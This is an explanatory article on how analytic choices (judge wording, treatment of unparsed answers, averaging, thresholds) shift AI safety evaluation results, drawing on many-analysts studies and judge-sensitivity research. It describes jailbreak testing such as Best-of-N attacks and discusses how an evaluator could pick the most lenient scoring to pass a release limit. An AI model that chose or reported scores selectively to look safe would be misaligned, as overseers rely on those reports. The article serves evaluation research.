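# Analyst degrees of freedom in AI safety evaluations and automated multiverse checks

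## How analytic choices enter a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something dangerous, or tends to. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether a language model can find software flaws that an attacker could exploit. Others measure propensity (how often a model behaves badly when nothing forces it to) or safeguards (whether it refuses requests it should refuse). The result is usually a number that people use to decide whether to release a model or which protections to add.

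To turn a model's answers into a safety score, analysts must decide what counts as a harmful answer, what to do with an answer the scoring program cannot read, and how to combine hundreds of scores into one. These decisions often have more than one reasonable option. Analyst degrees of freedom, also called researcher degrees of freedom, are the defensible choices open to whoever analyzes the data. A fork is a decision with two or more defensible options, and a specification is one complete analysis, with one option taken at every fork. AI agents can now run large numbers of specifications on the same data, and researchers disagree about whether this makes conclusions more robust or adds unseen choices.

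### From test items to a verdict

In an invented example, a developer wants to know how often a chat model helps with requests it should refuse, and will release the model only if fewer than 10% of its answers are harmful. The team picks 200 test items, each a request for help with something dangerous. It writes a prompt around each item and sends the prompt to the model, perhaps through a scaffold (software around the model that splits tasks, calls tools or has answers reviewed). The team stores the answers, and a judge model (a language model that scores another model's answers) labels each one harmful or safe. The team then excludes whatever it thinks should not count, calculates the share of harmful answers among the rest and compares it with 10%.

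Every stage has forks:

| Stage | Typical forks | New runs of the tested model? |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Which requests, how many, in which languages | Yes, unless the team only removes items |
| Prompt and scaffold | Wording, tools, safeguards on or off | Yes |
| Collecting answers | Randomness setting, reasoning effort, attempts per item | Yes |
| Scoring | Strict or broad definition of harm, matching rule or judge model, the judge's instructions | No |
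| Exclusions | Unparsed answers, refusals, technical errors, faulty items | No |
| Averaging | Mean, median or worst case; how to combine repeated attempts | No |
| Threshold | Fixed limit or comparison with another model; how to allow for sampling error | No, if the other model's answers are also on file |

The last column matters because re-analysis is easy. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), keeps a log of each run, and AISI's *Scoring Workflow* shows how to apply a new scorer to an old log, or four different judge models in a loop, without rerunning the tested model. Changing the prompt requires collecting all 200 answers again. A robustness check built on stored answers can therefore test the choices in the lower half of the table thoroughly, but it leaves the prompt, the scaffold and most choices about test items unchanged.

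Official guidance makes a similar distinction. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, separates generating outputs from evaluating them. Scoring should be the same for every model under comparison, but prompts and settings may differ between models when the aim is to find out the most each can do. The guidance mostly concerns capability tests and leaves out refusal tests, propensity tests and the interpretation of results, so the invented developer would find the stages there but no rule for interpreting the final number. A companion text from the US standards agency NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers analysing and reporting results, but NIST released it in January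 2026 as a draft for comment.

Some scoring forks change results by a large amount. An audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), reports that one model, Primus-Merged, scored 0.3% when its answers had to match the reference exactly and 80.0% when the same answers were checked only for how they began. *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026) describes a 76-point accuracy gap in tests on security logs that came from the parser, the code that pulls a label out of free text. Gaps this large probably don't always come from true forks, where each option is defensible. A rule that gives almost no credit to a model whose answers mostly begin correctly looks more like a mistake, and an analyst who found it should fix it rather than average over it. Judge models are a harder case because no single wording of their instructions is the correct one. *How Sensitive Are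 Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that the choice among 12 wordings moved one model's harmful rate by 24 points.

Published practice differs on how to score answers that a program cannot parse. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) traces its few parsing failures to models that gave contradictory answers, buried the answer in thousands of words or repeated one character endlessly. It excludes these failures from the accuracy figure because it attributes them to the models, not the parser. AISI's *Scoring Policy* for Inspect counts an answer in the wrong format as incorrect for the same reason, that the tested model produced it. The policy does exclude a judge model's unreadable verdict from the average, because that is a failure of the measurement.

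The disagreement hardly matters when parsing failures are rare, but they can be common. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) excludes unparsed answers from its exact-match scores, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they made up between 5.4% and 12.4% of the answers. Failure rates also differ between models. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a failure rate of 3.6% for the largest Gemma-3 model it tested and 32.4% for a small Llama-3 model. If unparsed answers were dropped, the Gemma score would be based on nearly all the questions and the Llama score on about two-thirds of them, which are probably not a random sample.

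In a test of dangerous capability, an incorrect answer is the reassuring outcome. By default, AISI's software gives an empty answer or a detected refusal a zero, just as it does an incorrect answer. That makes sense for a score of how much a model accomplished, but a model that refused every question about dangerous pathogens would get the same score as one that knew nothing about them. The difference matters if an attacker gets past the refusals.

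The method used to combine scores also affects the result. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) scored 20 models in 10 areas of safety and reports a mean of 73.2% and a median of 82.2%, with single scores as low as 8.7%. The nine-point difference is a sign that a few very bad results are pulling the mean down, and those results may be the ones that matter for safety. NAAIMES suggests using the mean for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. Analysts face the same choice when a model attempts an item several times. If it gives a harmful answer once in five tries, the item counts as 20% harmful under a mean, as safe under a majority vote, and as harmful under a rule that any harmful answer makes the item harmful.

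The threshold is another analytic choice. The developer's limit of 10% is absolute. *AILuminate* (2025), which describes a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, reserves its top grade for systems with at most 0.1% unsafe responses, but sets the other grades by dividing a system's unsafe rate by that of a reference system. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good", and a ratio of 3 or more earns "Poor". A relative limit partly cancels the effect of scoring choices, since a harsh judge raises both systems' unsafe rates, but it moves whenever someone changes the reference system.

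### Six harmful rates from the same answers

Back to the developer's 200 stored answers. Suppose 14 are harmful on a strict reading, under which an answer must give instructions that someone could really use. Another 8 are harmful only on a broad reading, which also covers general encouragement or partial hints. The scoring program cannot parse 10 more, and the team may drop them, count them as safe or count them as harmful. Two readings and three treatments make six specifications:

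| | Drop the 10 | Count them as safe | Count them as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reading | 14/190 = 7.4% | 14/200 = 7.0% | 24/200 = 12.0% |
| Broad reading | 22/190 = 11.6% | 22/200 = 11.0% | 32/200 = 16.0% |

The model stays within the 10% limit in two specifications and exceeds it in four. A report could accurately give only the 7.0% result, which is below the limit, or only the 16.0% result, which is well above it.

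For a rate of 7.0% from 200 answers, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, and the usual 95% confidence interval is roughly 3.5% to 10.5%. That interval describes how much the rate would move if the team drew another 200 requests of the same kind and scored them in the same way. It does not account for changes in the scoring, and four of the six rates lie outside it.

The model fails in four of the six analyses, but that fraction depends on which options the analyst listed, so it shouldn't be read as a 67% chance that the model is unsafe. The table does show where the analyses disagree. On the broad reading, the model fails however the analyst treats the unparsed answers. On the strict reading, the result depends on those ten answers, and the sensible next step is to read them. If five or fewer are harmful, the strict rate stays below 10%. Reading them won't settle the choice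 between strict and broad, because that depends on which kind of harm the developer meant the limit to control.

### Why trying several analyses raises false positives

A false positive is a test result that indicates an effect when there is none, and a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of producing one in that case. In the release decision, the corresponding error is passing a model whose true harmful rate is at or above the limit. If an analyst runs six independent tests, each with a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26.5%. An analyst who reports only the successful test will present that risk as 5%.

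Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, simulated a researcher who works with data containing no effect and tries several outcome measures until one gives a significant result. With ten uncorrelated measures, the false-positive rate rose to about 40%. It rose less when the measures were correlated, and larger samples did not lower the rate.

Specifications are normally correlated because they share data. If each of six analyses has a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one error is 5% when they are identical, 26.5% when they are independent, and usually somewhere in between when they are positively correlated. The invented evaluation is an extreme case. Whatever the 200 answers contain, the strict reading with unparsed answers counted as safe gives the lowest rate of the six, or ties for it, which makes it the most lenient rule. If any specification passes, this one does too,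 so the chance of finding a pass is the chance of passing under this rule. A developer who may choose after seeing the results is in effect always using it, even if they describe it as one reasonable option among several.

The problem can arise even when researchers run only one analysis. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish researchers who try many tests and report the best from researchers who run a single test but would have run a different one had the data looked different. They write the single test as T(y; φ(y)), where y is the data and φ(y) represents the analytic choices, which depend on the data. They think most researchers do this rather than deliberately fish for results, and they regret the term "researcher degrees of freedom" because it sounds like an accusation.

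The developer's team could do the same in good faith. It looks at the ten unparsed answers, sees mostly gibberish, and drops them. If they had been fluent answers in an odd format, it would have scored them by hand. Both decisions are sensible, and the team ran only one analysis. But an error rate covers all the data sets that might have turned up, so the analysis the team would have run on different answers counts too. *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem* (Rubin, 2017) sets out the reasoning in terms of replications. With a new sample, the analyst might take another path, and each such path is an additional test. The remedy in Gelman and Loken's scheme is to fix the analytic choices, φ, before seeing the data, y. The developer did only half of this, because it fixed the 10% limit in advance but left the scoring rule open.

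Analytic choices matter most when a model's harmful rate is close to the limit. Gelman and Loken drew their examples from psychology papers with small effects and noisy measurements, and they accept that multiplicity would not be a huge problem with large differences, big samples and good measurement. The same should hold for safety evaluations, though this is an inference from another field. If the limit is 10%, a model with a harmful rate of 0.2% will fall below it and a model with a rate of 60% will exceed it under almost any defensible scoring.

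### Multiverse analysis and the specification curve

When several specifications are defensible, one response is to run all of them, or a broad sample, and report the spread of results. Steegen et al. (2016) named this multiverse analysis. They demonstrated it on a psychology study that had linked women's fertility during the menstrual cycle to their religiosity, with opposite effects for single women and women in relationships. The original analysis of the first sample, 275 women, gave a p-value of 0.012, below the 5% threshold. Steegen et al. listed five analytic choices, such as which cycle days count as fertile and whether a woman who is "dating" counts as single. These gave 180 combinations, 60 of which were internally inconsistent. Of the remaining 120 analyses, 7 gave a significant result.

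The closely related specification curve plots the estimates from many specifications in order of size, with the choices behind each shown below. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, say a specification belongs in the set only if it is statistically valid, not redundant with another in the set, and theoretically justified, meaning that it tests the hypothesis in question. Their example of redundancy is taking the logarithm of x + 1 and then of x + 1.1.

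Simonsohn and colleagues tried the method on a disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Five decisions, including which storms to leave out and which regression model to use, produced 1,728 specifications. The estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Most were in the same direction as the original claim, but only 37 supported it with a statistically significant result. Critics had already published four letters objecting to particular choices in the original analysis, and Simonsohn and colleagues note that nearly 1,700 such letters were possible.

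Their method also accounts for the correlation between specifications. They repeatedly shuffle the names among the hurricanes and rerun all 1,728 specifications to see what the curve looks like when names have no effect. Each shuffled curve has the same overlap between specifications as the real one, so the two can be compared fairly without assuming that the specifications are independent. A safety evaluator comparing two models could do something similar by shuffling, item by item, which model gave which answer. An evaluator testing one model against a fixed limit has no labels to shuffle and would have to adapt the resampling methods that Simonsohn and colleagues recommend for data without random assignment.

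The three conditions help in assessing the developer's six specifications. Dropping the unparsed answers is statistically valid only if they resemble the rest, which is doubtful if the model garbles its output mainly when a request is dangerous. Counting all ten as harmful is easy to justify if the developer wants an upper bound, but hard to justify as a best estimate. Dropping them gives 7.4% and counting them as safe gives 7.0%, but the two choices are not redundant, because they rest on different assumptions and their results would differ more if 80 answers were unparsed instead of 10.

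Options that are defensible separately can also be indefensible in combination. In *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis across disciplines, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) describe four analytic decisions with 3, 2, 3 and 2 options, which make 36 possible specifications. They warn that an aggressive rule for removing outliers may be fine by itself but indefensible in a small sample with a complicated model. They judge a specification by whether it would survive peer review if it were the only one in the paper.

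Researchers have begun to apply multiverse methods to machine learning. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) applied one to a system that predicts who has public health insurance, and separated decisions about building the model from decisions about evaluating it. Evaluation decisions alone could give the same model very different fairness scores. They also point out that people make some decisions without considering an alternative, such as taking the logarithm of income because that is common practice. They add that people may not at first recognise other choices as decisions, such as moving a classification cutoff afterwards to meet an outside constraint.

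A multiverse that one analyst draws up is limited to the analytic choices that analyst noticed. Simonsohn and colleagues accept that competent researchers will disagree about which specifications are valid, and they expect a specification curve to clarify such disputes but not end them. A many-analysts experiment has independent teams answer the same question from the same data, and records which choices they make when nobody has given them a list.

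## What happens when many teams analyse the same data

*Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), an early many-analysts experiment, asked 29 teams whether soccer referees give more red cards (ejections) to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Every team received the same data on 2,053 players from the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, arranged as 146,028 player-referee pairs. Two raters who did not know the research question had scored skin tone from photographs. The teams still had to decide how to treat referees who hand out many cards, whether to adjust for a player's position or league, and which statistical model to use.

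The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and a value above 1 means darker-skinned players have higher odds of a red card. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found significantly higher odds for darker-skinned players, and nine found no significant effect. The teams had already commented on one another's methods and analyzed the data a second time, so this disagreement remained after peer feedback.

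In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people making risky decisions. Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether activity in a particular brain region tracked some feature of the task. No two teams prepared the images in the same way, according to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*. Poldrack, who co-authored the study, reports in *Analytic variability and multiverse analysis* that for five of the nine hypotheses, between 20% and 40% of teams answered yes. On such a hypothesis, two random teams would contradict each other between a third and half of the time. Researchers also bet on the outcomes in prediction markets, and even those with direct knowledge of the data overestimated how often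 teams would find significant effects.

The widest spread came from a question in social policy. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. To remove the usual pressures, the organizers promised every participant co-authorship whatever the result and required each team to submit its analysis plan before running its models. 71 teams produced 1,253 models. A little over half of the estimates did not differ significantly from zero, a quarter were significantly negative and 16.9% were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, making 89 conclusions in all. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and judged it untestable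 with these data in 12. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses, not one.

To explain the spread, Breznau and colleagues catalogued 166 features of the models and teams, and used the 107 that at least three teams shared to predict the results. Research design explained 2.6% of the variance in the estimates and researchers' characteristics at most 1.2%, while 95.2% remained unexplained. Since every team had the same data, analytic choices must have produced the differences, but knowing those choices one at a time hardly helps to predict a result. In a later simulation, cited in a reanalysis by Borjas and Breznau that is discussed below, combinations of choices explained much of the variation. For comparison, Breznau and colleagues built their own multiverse of 2,304 models, in which 23 decisions explained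 just over 16% of the variance. Results may therefore be easier to predict from analytic choices in a multiverse that one group designs than in the work of independent teams.

### Nonstandard errors

A range from 0.89 to 2.93 depends heavily on the two most extreme teams, and a count of significant results depends on the 5% threshold. *Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) treats disagreement between teams as a source of error comparable to sampling error. While a standard error reflects chance in drawing the sample, a nonstandard error describes how much an estimate varies across researchers analysing the same sample. It is the standard deviation or interquartile range of the teams' estimates for the same hypothesis, with one estimate per team. The interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the estimates, is less affected by a few extreme teams.

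Suppose six teams had each used a different one of the six specifications in the previous section's invented evaluation. The standard deviation of their harmful rates, which is the nonstandard error, would be 3.3 percentage points. The standard errors of the individual rates lie between 1.8 and 2.6 points. If the developer collected 20,000 answers with the same proportions of harmful and unparsed ones, the standard errors would fall to a tenth of their size, but the nonstandard error would still be 3.3 points.

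Menkveld and colleagues had 164 teams test the same hypotheses on the same financial data. According to *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), which repeats the exercise with AI agents, the original study involved six hypotheses about market quality, 343 researchers and the equivalent of 27 years of work, and the spread across teams rivaled the statistical uncertainty within any single analysis. If the variation between teams and the sampling error are independent and equal in size, their variances add, and the total uncertainty is √2, or about 1.4, times the standard error. A confidence interval that reflects only sampling error would then be about 30% too narrow.

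In the finance experiment, the spread was smaller for research that was easier to reproduce or that reviewers rated more highly, and it shrank when the project added stages of peer review. The immigration teams, by contrast, could change their preferred models after seeing everyone else's results, and none chose to. A smaller spread means only that the teams agree more, which could also happen if they adopted the same mistake. Participants in the finance experiment underestimated the size of the nonstandard errors, much as the bettors in the brain-imaging study had been too optimistic about significant findings.

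### One hundred published studies

The organizers of these experiments may have picked questions on which analysts were especially likely to disagree. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by drawing 100 studies from a stratified random sample of published articles. The articles came from 62 journals in fields such as economics, political science and psychology, and were published between 2009 and 2018. Studies were excluded if their data could not be obtained or if their original result had failed to reproduce under the original procedure. One claim from each of the 100 studies was given to at least five analysts, who worked independently. In all, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

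Each analyst had two tasks. In the first, they could run any analyses they liked but had to reach a single conclusion about whether the data supported the claim. In the second, they had to produce one statistical result for comparison with a particular result in the original paper. If the paper contained several suitable results, the organizers gave instructions, for example about exclusions, to specify which one to use. They never prescribed the statistical method.

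To compare results from different methods, Aczel and colleagues converted them where possible to Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between two groups in standard deviations. They had decided in advance to count a reanalysis as matching if its effect was within 0.05 of the original. The median original effect was 0.43, so for a study with that effect, a match meant a value between 0.38 and 0.48.

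| What Aczel and colleagues counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Reanalyses within ±0.05 of the original effect | 34% of 396 |
| Reanalyses within ±0.20 | 57% of 396 |
| Studies in which every reanalysis fell within ±0.05 | 5% of 95 |
| Studies in which every reanalysis fell within ±0.20 | 23% of 95 |
| Reanalyses that reached the original conclusion | 74% of 504 |
| Reanalyses that found no effect or were inconclusive | 24% of 504 |
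| Reanalyses that found the opposite effect | 2% of 504 |
| Claims that every reanalyst supported | 34% of 100 |
| Claims that more than half of the reanalysts supported | 80% of 100 |

By coincidence, 34% is both the share of reanalyses whose effect size matched the original and the share of claims on which all the analysts agreed with the original authors. Reanalyses reached the original conclusion much more often than they matched the effect size, and they rarely reversed it. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *Same Data, Different Results* (2026), a summary of the study, describes the new conclusions as "completely different" from the old ones, which can't be right when 74% were the same.

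Disagreement was also concentrated in some studies. If every reanalysis had the same 74% chance of confirming the original claim, five independent analysts would all confirm it about 22% of the time, but they did so 34% of the time. So some claims in the sample probably hold under almost any reasonable analysis, while others are much less robust than the average suggests.

Study design was the clearest predictor of whether results held up under reanalysis. Aczel and colleagues found that 44% of reanalyses of experiments fell within the narrow tolerance, against 28% for observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without controlling it. Nearly half of the claims from experiments had unanimous support, compared with less than a third of those from observational studies. This may be because experimenters control how the data arise and measure fewer variables, so analysts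 have fewer choices to make.

Most other factors made little difference to whether reanalyses matched the original results. Economics, political science and psychology differed little. Analysts who rated their statistical expertise higher matched the original results no more often than the rest, although most rated themselves near the top of the scale. Sample sizes looked nearly the same for reanalyses inside and outside the tolerance. Bad analysis did not seem to be the cause either, since claims held up slightly more often in analyses that peer evaluators rated as medium quality than in those they rated as high quality, though that difference might be noise. Aczel and colleagues call the study exploratory and did no significance tests on these comparisons.

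The reanalysts' effects tended to be smaller than the original ones, with a median of 0.35 compared with 0.43. The original authors may have leaned toward large effects, the reanalysts toward small ones, or both. Aczel and colleagues expect preregistration, in which researchers file their analysis plan before they see the results, to reduce this gap but do little about the spread among analysts. Choosing an analysis beforehand, as Gelman and Loken's remedy requires, doesn't make it better than the alternatives. The immigration experiment supports the expectation about spread, because its teams filed plans in advance and their results still varied widely.

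It is hard to know whether the study overstates or understates disagreement. Five analysts can't show the full range of reasonable analyses. They also had the original paper, which may have led them to use similar methods, though some may have chosen different ones because they wanted to find something new. Some of the discrepancies could also be errors by the new analysts or the original ones, since the peer evaluators judged descriptions of the methods and did not check the code.

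### Do analysts find what they already believe?

Two studies found no clear evidence that analysts disagreed because they wanted different answers. Silberzahn and colleagues surveyed their analysts' beliefs about the red-card hypothesis and found that these did not readily explain the estimates. Breznau and colleagues asked their analysts about their attitudes to immigration and belief in the hypothesis, and found no significant association with the results.

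Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the immigration data and reached a different conclusion. The earlier analysis had adjusted for the choices each team made, which removes any effect that researchers' views have through those choices. Without that adjustment, the 31 teams they classed as pro-immigration reported more positive effects on support for social programs than the 9 they classed as anti-immigration, with raw averages of 0.014 and −0.019 in standardized units. The gap grew to 0.085 (standard error 0.031) after they controlled for academic discipline, experience and team size. Combinations of five choices, among them which countries to include and whether to count immigrants already present or new arrivals, accounted for about two-thirds of that gap.

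In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced these numbers but argued that they depend on a coding error. They say Borjas and Breznau coded a variable in a way that effectively dropped 80 data points from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis, and that the effect is no longer significant once those points are restored. It also disappears under the weighting and outcome measure of the 2022 paper. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau deny that there was a coding error and stand by their conclusions. They had earlier run 883 specifications of their own regression, and ideology was significant at the 10% level in 88% of them. If Auspurg and Brüderl are right, those specifications did not vary the analytic choices that the result depends on.

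Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, report an average gap of 0.028 between pro- and anti-immigration researchers among 42 human teams, and use it as a benchmark for AI agents. Those 42 teams are the ones from the immigration experiment that had a stated position, so the figure is not separate evidence. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) sorts the teams into thirds instead, and finds that 28% of the anti-immigration third's estimates were significantly negative, compared with 25% for the neutral third.

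An effect of ideology is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from one experiment that was not designed to test for it and had nine teams on one side. Even in Borjas and Breznau's regressions, ideology and all the controls together explain about 7% of the variation in the estimates, so most of the variation has some other source.

### From shared data to safety evaluations

All of these experiments come from social science, brain imaging and finance, so applying them to safety evaluations is an inference. The finding most likely to carry over is that competent people who analyze the same answers will differ by an amount that the standard error leaves out, and that adding test items or choosing analysts with more experience won't reliably remove this difference. Its size is much less certain. A safety evaluation resembles an experiment more than a survey, because the evaluator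 controls what each model sees, and experiments did better in Aczel and colleagues' sample. Even so, 56% of the reanalyses of experiments missed the narrow tolerance. Such small differences rarely reversed a conclusion in social science, but they can reverse a release decision when a model's harmful rate is close to the limit.

The larger difference is that a safety evaluator usually generates the data as well as analysing it. Breznau and Rinke (2023) explain in *Reply to Engzell* that their design held the hypothesis and the data constant. Giving 29 teams the invented developer's 200 stored answers would also fix the data, so it would miss any disagreement about prompts and scaffolds.

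A fuller test would give the teams the model and the question and let them collect their own answers. The spread in their results would then reflect chance as well as their choices, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In a related setting, Poldrack trained two simple classifiers on 50 artificial data sets, using 1,000 random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices) for each. Their average accuracy was almost identical, at 0.7276 and 0.7280, but depending on the seed alone, either could beat the other by almost 10%. Teams testing a model would need to repeat their runs to separate this variation from differences caused by their methods.

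Because safety evaluators control their data, they can also collect it again, whereas the immigration teams could not rerun a 1996 survey with a clearer question. An evaluator who finds that the verdict depends on ten unparsed answers can fix the answer format and ask the model again.

Incentives also differ. Participants in Breznau and colleagues' study got the same reward whatever they found, whereas a developer testing its own model before release usually hopes it will pass. None of these experiments measured how much such a stake would change analysts' choices.

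## The view that safety results depend on unreported scoring choices

Studies of judge models provide more direct evidence about safety evaluations than the many-analysts experiments do. *MUSE* (2026), which describes a platform for safety tests, compares two judges on the same 190 answers from multi-turn conversations. GPT-4o labeled 12.1% of them as full compliance with a harmful request, and GPT-5.2 labeled 4.7%. The judges agreed on 83.7% of the answers, but in all 14 disagreements about full compliance, GPT-4o applied the label and GPT-5.2 didn't, so the disagreements didn't cancel out.

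The platform's developers published this comparison and explained why they chose GPT-5.2, but readers often get less information than that. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reviewed research on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They report that some teams train their own judge, others write new instructions for a general-purpose model, and some never specify how they scored the answers.

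On this view, a published harmful rate partly measures the judge. The scoring setup can change the rate by more than the reported error bars, and by more for some models than for others. Readers who don't know the setup can't correct for it.

### Twelve wordings of the same instructions

Xinran Zhang ran the most controlled test of judge wording, in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* Six models answered each of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored every answer under 12 sets of instructions. All 12 defined harm as specific, actionable information that would enable the behavior in the request. Half told the judge to break an answer into claims and assess each one, while the other half asked for one overall verdict. Half of each group also gave the judge the persona of a safety expert. Zhang wrote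 three versions of each of the four combinations, which were meant to be equivalent.

| Tested model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Swing across all 12 (points) | Largest swing from rewording alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 | 10.7 |
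| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Under the hypothetical developer's 10% limit, DeepSeek V3 would fail with every wording, and GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 would always pass. The other three models would pass with some wordings and fail with others.

Most of the variation came from rewording the judge's instructions. Switching between claim-by-claim and overall verdicts, or adding the persona, changed the average rate by only two or three points. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate was 21.1% when the judge was told to evaluate responses "using claim-level decomposition" and 35.1% when it was told to "decompose and evaluate" them "at the claim level". An evaluator probably couldn't have predicted this difference, and probably wouldn't have thought the choice of wording worth reporting.

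Changing the wording shifted some models' rates much more than others, but the ranking of the models mostly held. Zhang measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and found an average of 0.89. Six models make 15 pairs, so switching from one wording to another typically changed the order of one pair or none. Under all 12 wordings, DeepSeek V3 came last and MiniMax M2 came first or tied for first.

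The ranking was much less stable in the middle. When Zhang redrew the 400 requests at random 1,000 times, whether GLM-5 or Claude Sonnet ranked as safer depended on the wording in 84% of the samples. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) collects similar reversals from tests of jailbreaks. Even when the order of two models stays the same, the gap between them can change a lot. Claude Sonnet's rate was 1.6 points higher than GPT-4.1's under one wording and 16.7 points higher under another, and a buyer might ignore the first gap but not the second.

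Changing the judge model made rankings less stable but did not widen the swings. In a second experiment, Zhang divided the 12 wordings among three judge models. Average tau fell to 0.74, meaning two setups disagreed about roughly two pairs in 15. The largest swing was 25.0 points, almost the same as before, and the average swing fell from 13.4 to 11.4. GLM-5 was the harshest judge, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the wording, because GLM-5 received the third version of every instruction, and those versions had also produced the highest rates for most models when Claude Sonnet was the judge.

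Copyright requests account for more than three-quarters of the overall swing, by a rough calculation from the category figures. They make up a quarter of the HarmBench requests, and their harmful rate moved by 39.6 points, perhaps because people disagree about when a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. The swing was 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests, 3.5 for cybercrime and zero for harassment. For an evaluator who cares about weapons, 4.3 points is still a large swing because the average harmful rate in that category is only 5.5%.

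Zhang also excluded the 4.6% of verdicts that a program could not parse. Zhang reports small effects from a robustness check on that choice, but the check's starting figures resemble those of the three-judge experiment, so it may not cover the main result.

### Judges against human labels

Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment shows disagreement but not which verdicts were correct. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) compared judges with people in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They put 100 HarmBench requests to four open-weight models using five methods, ranging from simply asking to Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at each request. People rated only the answers that a judge called StrongREJECT had scored as harmful. They rated compliance from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), whether or not the model's instructions would have worked, and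 a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

The audit has 6,642 human labels. (The paper gives 6,442 in one place, but its two batches add up to 6,642.) People judged 1,437 of the answers (22%) harmful, so by the human standard almost four in five of StrongREJECT's positive verdicts were wrong.

Schwinn and colleagues tested four other judges on a subset of 2,746 answers, split evenly between harmful and harmless for each pairing of model and attack. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the judges' average accuracy was in the fifties. HarmBench's own judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Moving the cutoff between "harmful" and "safe" would not have fixed this. JailJudge, for example, had a 48% to 64% chance, depending on the attack, of scoring a random harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B above a random harmless one.

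Schwinn and colleagues attribute the failures to a mismatch between the answers developers use to validate judges and the answers that attacks produce. Attacks can distort a model's output, each model has its own style, and some harms, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognize than others. These factors interact, so a judge that works for an attack on one model may fail for the same attack on another.

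StrongREJECT had already removed most plain refusals, which are easy to score, so these results don't mean that judges are wrong about half of all answers. If 90% of a model's answers were refusals, a judge that recognized every refusal and guessed on the rest would be right 95% of the time. A judge can therefore agree closely with people in an ordinary validation test but be nearly useless on the answers that determine whether an attack worked.

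Repeated attempts make a false positive more likely, because researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its answers. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. Over 10,000 independent attempts, it has a 63% chance of reporting at least one success against a model that gave only harmless answers. An analyst who keeps trying tests until one is significant raises the chance of a false positive in the same way.

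Schwinn and colleagues corrected success rates of the kind papers report by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are correct. At a precision of 22%, a reported success rate of 90% would become about 20%. In their main example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The correction is crude and may be too large. It treats each success as if it depended on a single flagged answer, and it can't add back harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed, because nobody rated those.

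Government institutes have found errors in the other direction. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members of NAAIMES tested two models in ten languages. Judge and human labels differed on more than 5% of answers in six languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Most often, the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content.

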